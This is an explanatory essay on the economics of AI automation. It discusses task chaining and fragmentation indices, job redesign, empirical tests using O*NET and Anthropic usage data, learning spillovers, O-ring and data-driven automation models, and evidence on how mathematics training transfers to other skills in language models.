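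The paper shows this with four tasks. Two are fairly easy for AI. Each takes 8 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds 70% of the time with a 6-minute check. The other two are hard. Each takes 6 minutes by hand, and AI succeeds 30% of the time with a 3.5-minute check. If easy and hard tasks alternate, AI does none of them, because even an easy task done alone takes 8.6 minutes with AI, compared with 8 by hand. The total is 28 minutes. If the two easy tasks come first, AI can do both in a chain, which takes 12.2 minutes rather than 16. Changing only the order therefore lets AI do half the tasks and cuts the total to 24.2 minutes.

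Demirer and colleagues summarise the arrangement of a workflow in a fragmentation index. Suppose every check takes one unit of time and every task takes at least one unit by hand. The index is then:

FI = Σ(1 − *q*ᵢ) × min(*h*ᵢ, 1/*q*ᵢ) + Σ*q*ᵢ − Σ*q*ᵢ₋₁*q*ᵢ

The index is the average cost for a manager who knew in advance which tasks AI would get right at the first attempt. This manager would put each unbroken run of successes into one chain, with one check, and do every other task separately in whichever way is cheaper. Only the last sum depends on the order of the tasks. It adds up the products of neighbouring success rates, so it is larger, and the index lower, when the tasks that AI does well are next to each other. With two tasks at a success rate of 0.7 and two at 0.3, the sum is 0.63 if they alternate and 0.79 if the two reliable ones come first, which saves 0.16 of a check.

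The index is a rough guide. Under the same assumptions, the proof guarantees only that it lies between 0.25 and 1.25 times the lowest possible cost, which doesn't rule out a fivefold difference in that cost between two workflows with the same index.

### Why a small improvement can reorganise the work

Let α stand for the general quality of AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let AI's success rate at a task be α raised to the power *d*, where *d* is the task's difficulty. In the paper's example, a hard task with *d* = 11 comes before an easy one with *d* = 1. The hard task takes 6 minutes by hand and 3.5 to check, and the easy one takes 8 by hand and 4 to check. The cheapest arrangement changes as AI improves:

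| AI quality α | Cheapest arrangement | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Both by hand | 14.0 |
| 0.5 | Both by hand, or easy task by AI | 14.0 |
| 0.6 | Easy task by AI | 12.7 |
| 0.7 | Easy task by AI | 11.7 |
| 0.8 | Easy task by AI | 11.0 |
| 0.9 | Easy task by AI | 10.4 |
| 1.0 | Both in one chain | 4.0 |

Improving AI quality saves no time until quality reaches 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.9, each improvement saves less time than the one before, because the firm is still using AI for the same task. At about 0.92, the firm switches to using AI for a chain of tasks. An extra 0.01 of quality saves about 3 seconds just below that point and about 80 seconds just above it.

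At the switch, AI goes from doing one task to doing both, so the number of automated tasks changes abruptly. The total time doesn't jump, because the two arrangements take equally long at that point, but costs begin to fall faster.

Chaining also lets AI take over the hard task sooner. On its own, the task would be cheaper to do with AI only once AI quality reached about 0.95, where AI succeeds 58% of the time. In the chain, AI takes it over at 0.92, where it succeeds about 42% of the time. A forecast that uses a separate threshold for each task would therefore predict the hard task's automation too late, at least if the single check works as the model assumes.

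The economy as a whole could still change smoothly if workflows' thresholds are well spread out, since workflows differ in their tasks and so in their thresholds. With additional assumptions, Demirer and colleagues show that many firms of this kind add up to a CES production function with an elasticity below 1, the form that forecasters already use. The arrangement of tasks then affects only the function's parameters, so economy-wide data cannot reveal it.

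The authors connect these thresholds to the "productivity J-curve", the pattern in which a new technology disappoints for years before its benefits appear. Burnham reports Shahidi's view that the costs of adopting AI exceed the gains until a firm reaches the threshold. The model explains the slow start and the later acceleration, but not an initial loss, because it counts only workers' time and its firms use AI only where that saves time.

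### Redrawing jobs

The analysis so far covers the short run, in which the firm can choose where to use AI but each worker's job and wage stay the same. In the long run, the firm can also divide the tasks among workers differently.

A job that covers more tasks requires more skills, and the model makes the hourly wage proportional to their sum. The firm pays that wage for every minute, including minutes that need only one of the skills. Splitting the job avoids this waste, but then one worker has to explain the unfinished work to the next, which is the hand-off cost. For each job:

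Cost = total skill × (total working time + hand-off time)

A professor, for example, wipes the board himself or herself because finding and briefing a cheaper worker in the middle of a lecture would cost more than the professor's time.

In the paper's example, three tasks need skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 units of time. A hand-off after the first task takes 3 units, and one after the second takes half a unit. Three separate jobs cost 18.5. Combining the first two tasks into one job avoids the long hand-off and lowers the cost to 18, the lowest of any design.

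Now suppose AI takes over the first task, and checking its work takes as long as doing the task did but needs a skill of only 1. Three separate jobs then cost 10.5 and the combined design costs 11, so the firm should split the work. Splitting is the better choice here because AI has made the worker who spends time on the hand-off cheaper to employ. In other cases AI favours broader jobs, because the firm wastes less money on idle skills when each task needs less skill or less time. The paper therefore makes no prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

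Hand-offs also affect the timing of automation. A single worker can start a chain within their own job as soon as AI is good enough. A chain that runs from one clerk's work into another's changes both jobs, so the firm has to reorganise first, even if AI could already do every task in the chain.

### Three tests on current AI use

Demirer and colleagues test the short-run predictions on O\*NET tasks. They count a task as exposed if it scored 0.5 or 1 in the human ratings from Eloundou and colleagues. They measure actual use with the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. About 44% of tasks count as exposed and 13% as done with AI. O\*NET does not record the order of tasks, so the researchers used GPT-5-mini to put each occupation's tasks into a typical order.

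The October 2026 version of the paper adds a second data set, in which people rather than a model recorded the order. Its 13,482 tasks, in 525 groups, come from APQC, a productivity and quality organisation whose members document business processes such as procurement and order management. The authors gave each task the labels of the O\*NET task with the most similar wording. They counted the many tasks without a good match as neither exposed nor done with AI, which left 12% exposed and 4% done with AI.

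#### Do AI tasks come in runs?

In the O\*NET data, runs of AI tasks have an average length of 1.45. They are longer than the runs produced by 1,000 random shuffles of the tasks within each occupation, or by 1,000 random exchanges of tasks between related occupations. In the APQC data the average is only 1.16, but this is also longer than chance would produce.

So AI use does cluster, but the runs are short. They average 1.45 tasks, so more than half are a single task. Under the model's definition, a single-task run involves no automation, because a person checks the result. Anthropic's index dates from 2025, so it may miss longer runs that current AI agents complete.

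#### Does AI use next door make a difference?

The next test compares similar tasks in different occupations. O\*NET groups its tasks into "detailed work activities", such as analysing operational or research data. The authors took 10,708 tasks from 1,748 of these activities and estimated how the probability that AI does a task varies with AI use one and two places away. All the estimates allow for the task's own exposure and the number of tasks in the occupation. The table gives the difference in percentage points when AI does the neighbouring task:

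| Position of the neighbouring task | No further controls | Within the same major occupation group | Within the same work activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two before | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| One before | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| One after | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Two after | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses the 4,096 tasks in activities where AI does some tasks and people do others. About half of the original association disappears with the stricter comparisons, so part of it reflected differences between types of work. The rest is still sizeable, given that AI does only about 13% of O\*NET tasks overall. It appears only between immediate neighbours, which fits the model because most runs are too short to reach a task two places away.

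#### Do scattered tasks get less AI?

The authors use a simpler fragmentation index to measure how tasks are arranged in real workflows. If a workflow has *m* tasks, of which *k* are exposed in *r* separate runs, the index is (*m* − *k* + *r*)/*m*. For a workflow with five tasks, two of them exposed, the index is 4/5 if the exposed tasks are side by side and 1 if they are apart. The authors hold the share of exposed tasks constant so that the index reflects only how scattered those tasks are.

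In the 525 APQC groups, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index is associated with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of tasks done with AI. Across 872 O\*NET occupations, the estimates range from −0.09 to −0.01, and none is distinguishable from zero. The authors suggest that the effect is easier to detect where people recorded the real order of the work. That is plausible, but the two data sets also differ in the work they cover and the quality of their labels, so the disagreement leaves this prediction less well supported than the other two.

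### How far the tests support the model

The O\*NET results depend on a task order that GPT-5-mini generated. When the authors tried ten other prompts, two of the resulting orders agreed on about 80% of task pairs on average, and the main results held. The method also recovered much of the known order in the APQC processes and in eight logs of real work. But two orders can agree on most pairs and still give a task different immediate neighbours, which are what matter here. A language model might also put similarly worded tasks next to each other, whatever the prompt. If AI suits those tasks for the same reason, clusters would appear even without chaining.

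The APQC data avoid this problem but may have a similar one. Neighbouring tasks in a documented process often have similar names, so several of them could match the same O\*NET task and receive the same label, which would be enough to produce runs. The APQC data also contain too few comparable tasks to repeat the neighbour test, so the test that comes closest to measuring a spillover depends entirely on the generated order.

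The paper addresses the problem of similar neighbours mainly by comparing tasks within the same work activity. This removes much of the difference between tasks, though not all. For example, "analysing operational or research data" includes astronomers analysing their results on computers, which people do with Claude, and interviewers tallying hospital outpatients, which they don't. The paper also repeats the comparison using only tasks that GPT-5-mini judged to be really alike. This excluded the interviewers' task, and the estimates stayed similar. The comparison still doesn't remove differences between workplaces, such as how much of their work is already digital.

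An earlier version of the paper tested more directly whether AI use in neighbouring tasks predicts that Claude does a task largely on its own, rather than with a person's help. Within the same work activity, the association was only one or two percentage points and not distinguishable from zero. This is weaker than one would expect if chains were common. However, the label for working alone describes how a conversation went, not whether the task was part of a chain, so the result isn't strong evidence against the model.

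All the data come from a single period, so they cannot show whether AI use in one task came before AI use in the next. The regression would look the same if AI use in either task influenced the other, or if each influenced the other. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

The tests also cannot distinguish chaining from standardisation, which would make AI use cluster among immediate neighbours too. One could separate the two by comparing cases where a person checks the work between tasks with cases where nobody does. If chaining is the cause, the association should largely disappear where a person checks, whereas a fixed format would help the next task either way. Claude's conversation data don't allow this comparison, because two neighbouring tasks may come from different users at different firms, and a user who asks for a finished report may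 leave no separate record of the analysis behind it.

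## Why the last tasks in a workflow can matter more than the first

Chaining and fixed formats both lower the cost of automating the next task. Two economic models from 2026 instead concern how much a firm gains from automating it, and both focus on the person who does the remaining work. In Philip Trammell's model, people get worse at their remaining tasks when machines take over the others, while in Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's model they get better.

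### When doing one task helps with another

Employers usually hire people for jobs that combine many tasks. Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* (2026) suggests that this may be because doing one task makes a person more productive at related tasks. For example, a clerk who enters invoices learns which suppliers make mistakes, and so matches invoices faster. Trammell calls this a learning spillover. It changes how productive a person is, whereas an automation spillover changes what it costs to use a machine.

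*The import of cross-task productivity*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. Suppose each task takes four hours per feature, and AI takes over the writing at no cost. If the programmer can debug AI's code as fast as their own, the feature takes four hours instead of eight. If they debug it only 80% as fast, the feature takes five hours. At 50%, it takes eight, so AI saves no time. Below 50%, the programmer should keep writing the code by hand.

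Now suppose AI can also debug, so the feature needs none of the programmer's time. At 80% productivity, automating the writing saved three hours, and automating the debugging saves the other five. At 50%, automating the writing saved nothing, and automating the debugging saves all eight.

This can change what the firm buys. If the effect also works in reverse, writing takes five hours for someone who no longer debugs. If software for each task costs as much per feature as 3.5 hours of the programmer's time, neither program is worth buying alone, because each would save only three hours. Together, at the same prices, they save eight hours and cost the equivalent of seven.

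Trammell's main result is that learning spillovers can make output convex in automation, meaning that each additional automated task adds more output than the one before. For example, in a hypothetical job with four two-hour tasks, each task a worker gives up lowers their productivity at the remaining tasks by an eighth of its original level if learning is mild, or a quarter if it is strong.

| Tasks automated | Hours of work, no learning | Hours, mild learning | Hours, strong learning |
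|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without learning, automating each task saves two hours. With mild learning, the savings grow from 1.1 hours for the first task to 3.2 hours for the last. With strong learning, all the savings come from automating the last task.

In Trammell's model, workers keep doing some tasks that machines could do, because the practice helps them with the tasks that machines can't do. This is efficient, so low use of AI in a highly exposed occupation need not mean that managers are slow to adopt it or that the software is hard to install. Trammell offers the model as one possible explanation for why language models can do so many small tasks without a large effect on productivity.

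How long the effect lasts probably depends on what the worker receives from the machine. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) includes a similar burden, since a worker who receives half-finished work has to reconstruct what came before. In that model, automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, and can widen it when running the machine requires knowledge of the surrounding work. So the standardisation that makes the next task cheaper to automate may also weaken learning spillovers. For example, a programmer loses less by not writing the code if AI always delivers it in a familiar structure with a clear explanation.

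### Machines that learn across jobs

Trammell adds that the gains grow further if machines also learn by doing and can do a wider range of tasks than any one person. Most of what a bookkeeper learns on the job never reaches the person who plans deliveries, but a machine that did both jobs could apply what it learned in one to the other.

Suppose a machine that does one job produces 10 units, and each additional job it takes on raises its output in every job by one unit. It would produce 11 units in each of two jobs, or 22 in total, and 19 in each of ten jobs, or 190 in total. Trammell concludes that automating two jobs would have more than twice the effect of automating one.

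This part of the model contains an automation spillover. If experience in bookkeeping makes the machine better at planning deliveries, a firm can automate the planning to the same standard for less money. The spillover occurs only if the machine keeps learning after installation or its developer retrains it on what happened in each job.

### An experiment on what programmers learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something close to Trammell's premise. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

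The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, or about three quarters of a standard deviation. A gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments (p = 0.010). Anthropic, which supported the research, reports a slightly wider gap, with averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The AI group finished in 23 minutes on average and the other group in 25, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The group without AI learned more even though four of its members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished.

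The gap was largest on the debugging questions, as we would expect from Trammell's example. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, so this result is weaker evidence than the overall score. They suggest that people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used AI seemed to matter a lot. The four who left all the coding to AI finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven others asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two people let AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result. They took 24 minutes and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. But if the pattern is real, people can learn much of what a task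 teaches without doing all of it, and learning spillovers would hold back automation less than the table above suggests.

Trammell welcomed the experiment as finding "basically just that". It supports the direction of the effect, at least for people new to a tool, but it is weak evidence about the size, because a quiz score does not measure how much longer someone would take to debug AI's code. A programmer with ten years' experience of Trio would lose less by skipping one more exercise. The experiment also tested general knowledge of a library, whereas in Trammell's example the person needs to know a particular piece of code, which even an expert has to read before fixing.

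GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because users spend less time working out what to ask. But agents can also do much of the debugging, and where they do it reliably, the programmer's lost skill hurts the firm less.

### When freed time improves the remaining work

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) builds on the O-ring model that Autor used, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the quality of a product is the quality of each task multiplied together. Gans and Goldfarb add that a worker has a fixed amount of time and spends any time that a machine frees on the remaining tasks, which they call the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and so takes more care over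 strategy.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the algebra. A worker with *H* hours divides them among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. A machine does a task at quality θ for a rent of *r*. Because the qualities multiply, the worker does best by dividing the time equally. Once machines do *k* of the tasks:

Output = θ^k × (*aH*/(*n* − *k*))^(*n* − *k*)

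Take three tasks, three hours and *a* = 1, so that each task starts with one hour and a quality of 1:

| Tasks automated | Quality of each human task | Output | Output if θ = 1 | Output if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | θ × 1.5² | 2.25 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 3 | θ² × 3 | 3 | 6.75 |
| 3 | none | θ³ | 1 | 3.38 |

A machine as good as the worker was (θ = 1) more than doubles output, only because the worker has more time for the other two tasks. Output rises as long as θ is above 0.44, so the machine can be less than half as good as the worker was.

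The table also shows why automating one task changes the return to automating another. At θ = 1.5, the first machine adds 2.38 units of output and the second adds 3.38. If each machine rents for the value of 2.6 units, renting one loses money, but renting two adds 5.75 units and costs 5.2, so the firm should rent both or neither. At θ = 1, the first machine adds 1.25 units and the second adds only 0.75, so a firm facing a lower rent might well stop at one. In this example, the second machine adds more than the first only if θ is above about 1.23.

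Adoption can therefore be sudden even when machines improve gradually. With a rent of 2.6, the firm automates nothing while θ is below about 1.44, then automates two tasks at once. For this reason, Gans expects firms to adopt tools in packages rather than one at a time.

### Why better human work can delay automation

After the firm has automated two tasks, the worker spends all three hours on the last one and does it three times as well as before. A machine now has to compete with that higher quality, although the task itself is no harder for a machine. If the worker's pay equals half a unit of output, the firm should replace the worker only when θ reaches about 3.2, compared with about 1.7 if the worker's quality at the last task had stayed at 1.

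Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers can earn more under partial automation, because machines raise the value of the work people still do. Higher pay gives the firm more reason to replace them, but the effect is small in this example. If pay rises from half a unit to three units, the threshold falls only from 3.2 to about 2.95.

The delay is less certain if the firm can sell as much as it can make. Three machines with no worker would cover their rent once θ reached about 2, so the firm could then open a fully automated line and keep the worker on the better line. The worker would still have a job, but machines might soon produce most of the output.

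The example also makes the generous assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. Spending three times as long checking an invoice won't make it three times as correct. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the first machine needs a quality of 0.67 rather than 0.44 to raise output, and the worker's quality at the last task rises to 1.7 rather than 3. For work such as data entry, where a task is either right or wrong, extra attention may add almost nothing.

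Workers also have to be able to move their time between tasks. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) notes that most models let workers shift effort between tasks without loss, and builds a model in which the ease of shifting can take any value. If workers can't shift effort at all, each has a fixed amount for each task. In the example above, the worker would then do the last task no better than before, and the delay would disappear. A receptionist who has to stay at the desk in case somebody comes in is close to this case.

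There is some field evidence for the focus mechanism, the idea that people do a task better when they have fewer others. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports an experiment in which supermarket cashiers alternated between their usual job and only scanning goods. They scanned over 10% faster when they did not have to take payment, and the researchers ruled out customer sorting and learning as explanations. However, the experiment measured speed, and the gain was far smaller than the threefold improvement in the example.

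The cashier and programmer examples seem to lead to opposite conclusions because writing code teaches a programmer a lot about debugging it, while taking payment teaches a cashier nothing about scanning. In many jobs, automating one task probably both frees time for the others and takes away knowledge that helps with them. For example, a lawyer who no longer reads the documents has more time for strategy but knows less about the case.

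### Replacing the whole job

Imas gives another reason why the last task can be worth more to automate. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If it is the only task left in a job, the firm saves the worker's whole wage, but if 19 others remain, it still needs the worker. Imas therefore expects firms to invest more in automating jobs with few core tasks, such as long-distance lorry driving, than jobs such as management consulting, where people do at least seven or eight distinct things.

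The strength of this incentive depends on whether the firm cuts staff as it automates each task. Suppose a firm pays 200 people a total of $12 million a year to do the same job, made up of 20 equally long tasks. If it can cut staff after each task is automated, every task saves 5% of the wage bill, or $600,000 a year, and the last is worth no more than the first. A $10 million project to automate one task then takes nearly 17 years to pay for itself. But if everyone stays and spends the freed time on the remaining tasks, the firm saves no wages on the first 19 tasks and $12 million a year on the last, so a $10 million project to automate that last task pays for itself in ten months.

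So Imas's argument fits best where firms can't easily cut staff in small steps, as in an office with a single clerk, or where the focus mechanism makes it worthwhile to keep everyone. But in the second case, automating the last task also means giving up the improved human work, so a firm may do better to wait even if it could save a large wage bill.

A reader commenting on Imas's essay suggests that firms might invest nothing in automating a 20-task job until technology developed elsewhere can do 19 of the tasks, and then replace the workers almost overnight. This could happen only if automating the first 19 tasks would benefit the firm too little to be worthwhile. In the O-ring model, automating them often benefits the firm a great deal because it raises the quality of everything else.

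### How output changes along the way

A firm automates task *j* when the gain exceeds the cost, and both can depend on the set of tasks A that machines already do:

*b*ⱼ(A) > *c*ⱼ(A)

An automation spillover lowers the cost, *c*. Learning between tasks, the focus mechanism and the incentive to replace a whole job all change the gain, *b*. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* describes another effect on *b*, which arises when the firm doesn't know which tasks its workers prefer. If this lack of information is a serious problem, automating one task can make human labour more expensive for the others, which reverses the negative price spillover described earlier and gives the firm more reason to automate those tasks too.

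The models predict very different output while automation is incomplete. The next table shows one worker's daily output in the earlier job with four equal tasks, starting at 1. In the O-ring column, quality counts as output and the machines are as good as the worker originally was.

| Tasks automated | No interaction | Mild learning | Strong learning | O-ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
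| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | Labour sets no limit | Labour sets no limit | Labour sets no limit | 1.0 per set of machines |

If there is only an automation spillover, output still follows the "no interaction" column, but the firm moves to the next row sooner. Output accelerates even in that column, because saving two hours raises output more when fewer hours of work remain. A late surge in output per worker is therefore poor evidence for Trammell's model. Finding that people spend longer on their remaining tasks after automation than they did before would be better evidence.

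Early results of automation can mislead in either direction. If learning between tasks is strong, a firm that has automated three of the four tasks may see no gain, and its managers could wrongly conclude that automating the fourth isn't worth the money. If the O-ring model is right, automating the first two tasks quadruples output, automating the third adds nothing, and replacing the worker altogether makes the product much worse until machines improve.

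To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to follow the same workers before and after adoption. Gans calls for records of how long people spend on each task and measures of how well they do the tasks that remain. For the programmer, this would mean timing fixes to comparable bugs in AI-written code and in the programmer's own code, and counting how many of the fixes keep working.

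## Data from one task that helps to automate another

Records from invoice-entry software could help a developer train programs for matching or payments, even if the programs never exchanged files. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the MIT economists Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia work out how far automation would spread through an economy in which machines improve mainly by getting more data.

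### A model in which work produces data

Each task has its own stock of data, *D*, which grows by one unit whenever somebody or something completes a unit of the task. Data never wear out, and every producer can use all of them for free. How well machines do task *i* depends on its effective data, *E*, which can include data from other tasks:

Machine productivity at task *i* = *f*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ^η, where *E*ᵢ = the sum over all tasks *j* of *W*ᵢⱼ × *D*ⱼ

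The weight *W*ᵢⱼ measures how useful data from task *j* are for task *i*, and *f*ᵢ measures how well machines turn data into performance at task *i*. A weight may be high because the two tasks use the same skill, or because AI systems generalise from one to the other. The weights can follow any pattern. For example, data from each task might help only with similar tasks, or data from one task, such as mathematical reasoning, might help with many others.

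The exponent η lies between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of data helps less than the one before. At η = 0.2, the value in most of the authors' simulations, doubling the data makes machines 15% more productive, and doubling their productivity takes 32 times as much data. The formula is based on the finding that a language model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. It also assumes that economic productivity is inversely proportional to error, or to some power of error. The authors acknowledge that this is a big assumption.

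In the model, people are equally productive at every task, and a firm uses either people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. The automation frontier separates the tasks machines do from the tasks people do. In the basic version, the number of workers and the stock of machines, including computers, are fixed.

In this model, entering an invoice produces the same amount of data whether a clerk or a program does it. Automating invoice entry therefore helps to automate matching only if the office then enters more invoices. In practice, software keeps fuller records than clerks do, which would add to the spillover.

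### When automation becomes complete

Suppose first that there are no spillovers, so data help only with the task they came from. Whether automation becomes complete then depends on η and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1/η, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero. If σ is above 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how well machines use their data, people keep some tasks forever.

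The threshold comes from comparing two tasks that machines do. If task A has twice as much data as task B and the tasks are otherwise alike, A's output and new data are both 2^(ησ) times B's. With η = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, A produces only 1.07 times as much new data as B, so the two-to-one ratio of their data shrinks. With σ = 5.5, A produces 2.14 times as much, so the ratio grows. The ratio stays the same at σ = 5, which is 1/η.

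When σ is above the threshold, machines go to the tasks with the most data, where their work produces more data and leads to the use of still more machines. Using a machine on any other task means giving up more and more output, so people remain cheaper for those tasks. People can even take back tasks that machines used to do.

Below the threshold, diminishing returns prevent this runaway improvement in any task. People produce data as they do the remaining tasks, so machines keep getting better at those too. If tasks are complements (σ below 1), labour also becomes more expensive relative to machines, because machine output becomes plentiful as machines improve and the work people do becomes the bottleneck. Eventually, a machine can do any given task more cheaply than a person.

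The elasticities in Tadepalli's forecasts of AI research are all below 1, and 1/η is always above 1. If similar values hold for the whole economy, the model predicts complete automation even without spillovers. This prediction assumes that machine productivity grows without limit as data accumulate. If machines levelled off below human performance at some tasks no matter how much data they had, people could keep doing those tasks.

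With spillovers, automation becomes complete at any σ and any η, as long as data from every task can reach every other task. The data can pass through other tasks on the way, but the chains can't be too long or too weak. Suppose task A shares 1% of its data with task B. B's effective data are then at least a hundredth of A's, and at η = 0.2 machines are at least about 40% as productive at B as at A. A can't keep moving further ahead of B, because growth in A's data also adds to B's.

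Data spillovers between tasks change how far automation eventually goes only if the tasks are very easy to substitute for one another. If tasks are complements, spillovers affect only the timing. In the simulations, stronger spillovers gave complementary tasks a one-time boost but did not change the long-run pace. Spreading the same total spillover over more tasks made little difference, because no task had much less data than the others.

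The pattern of spillovers matters more in the short run. The paper describes an economy with a "core" of data-rich tasks, such as software, and a "periphery" of everything else. If little data flows outwards, machines may take over the core long before they reach the periphery. The paper adds that stronger spillovers inside the core can further delay automation in the periphery, because a more productive core draws in machines, but under its formula this happens only if σ is above 1. At σ = 2, making machines four times as productive in the core doubles the productivity they need to be worth using in the periphery. At σ = 0.5, it cuts that requirement to a quarter.

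### Why the last tasks take so long

Even where automation is complete in the limit, people's share of tasks falls slowly. With a fixed stock of machines and σ below 1/η, it eventually falls as a power of time:

Share of tasks done by people ∝ *t*^(−η/(1−η))

When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining tasks, and competition among them makes labour cheaper relative to machines. To halve people's share of tasks again, machines have to become about twice as productive at the next task. At η = 0.2, doubling productivity takes 32 times as much data. Data arrive about twice as fast because twice as many people work on each remaining task, but the next halving still takes about 16 times as long as the last.

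In an exponential decline, by contrast, every halving takes the same time. The table compares how many of today's tasks people would still be doing later under the two kinds of decline. The figures are invented, and in every case people's share of tasks halves in the first ten years.

| Years from now | Exponential decline | Power law, η = 0.5 | Power law, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
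| 20 | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| 50 | 3% | 17% | 34% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9% | 29% |

The exponential decline reaches 1% after 66 years. The power law takes 990 years at η = 0.5 and about 67 million years at η = 0.2. By then, machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would still be cheaper because machines would be scarce.

The slow tail therefore depends heavily on holding the stock of machines fixed. The same equations imply that, once most tasks are automated, doubling the stock roughly halves people's share of tasks, even without new data. If the stock grew exponentially, their share would fall at least exponentially. Farboodi, Koh and Xia cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year. The power law is best read as describing how fast automation would proceed if only data grew.

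### Which data the market neglects

A firm that produces data for everyone has no reason to consider how useful the data will be later. The paper examines the effect of this by comparing the market with a planner who chooses where to use machines. Its simplified economy has no workers, no spillovers, and two groups of tasks, one with more data than the other.

If σ is below 1/η, the market initially puts too few machines on the tasks with little data. The planner would give up some output now to build up data where a shortage is holding back production. If σ is above 1/η, the planner would put even more machines on the data-rich tasks than the market does. The market and the planner agree only when σ equals 1/η. In simulations that include workers, with σ at or below 1/η, the planner also automates faster than the market.

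If tasks are complements, the neglected data come from the tasks that machines do worst. Spillovers would probably add to the neglect of any task whose data are useful elsewhere. Real firms also keep many records private, which gives them more reason to collect data but stops other firms from using those records.

### Growth and wages

In the model, if people can also invest part of the economy's output in new machines, output becomes infinite by a finite date, even without spillovers. More data make each machine more productive, the extra output pays for more machines, and those machines produce more data. Either process alone gives only finite growth. The result assumes that machines are equally good at every task. Since no real economy can produce an infinite amount, the result is better read as a prediction that growth accelerates until something outside the model, such as energy, runs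 short.

With a fixed workforce, the wage depends on total output multiplied by the share of tasks that people do. If output rises tenfold while that share falls to a tenth, the wage stays the same. When σ is below 1/η, the rise in output and the fall in people's share cancel in the long run, so wages rise at first and then level off, even if the stock of machines grows. If automation stops partway, people's share stops falling and wages rise with output indefinitely.

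Complementary tasks are usually good for wages, but in this model the work that humans still do also produces the data used to automate it.

### Does training in one subject help with others?

Nobody has measured the weights *W* for real work. Computer scientists disagree about how much AI systems transfer what they learn in one domain to another. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he saw some evidence that learning to code improves general reasoning but wanted a lot more. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results.

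Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. They then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, here from a larger model. They trained another by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

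Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a coding test from 29.7% to 40.6% and on graduate-level science questions from 42.6% to 57.7%. Imitating the larger model's detailed reasoning also raised the science score, but it lowered the coding score to 21.9% and the score for following instructions from 69.2% to 42.3%.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with the same Qwen model and with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used 48,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning and 40,000 worked solutions for imitation. The table gives scores in per cent for some of their 18 tests:

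| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, reinforcement | Qwen, imitation | Gemma before | Gemma, reinforcement | Gemma, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 18.8 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 8.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
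| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |

Reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data improved Qwen's results on 8 of the 14 tests in other subjects, but Gemma's on only 4. It also made Qwen worse at using tools, while Gemma got better at it. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but its tool-use score fell slightly further, to 20.6%.

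Some of the apparent transfer may come from how the tests work. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model scored 10.7% on the planning test in the 2025 study and 54.3% in the 2026 one, but afterward it scored almost the same in both, at 65.4% and 66.1%. The gain was about 55 points or 12, depending on how the researchers ran the test. A model fresh from its initial training often fails to give its answer in the expected form, and any further training might fix that.

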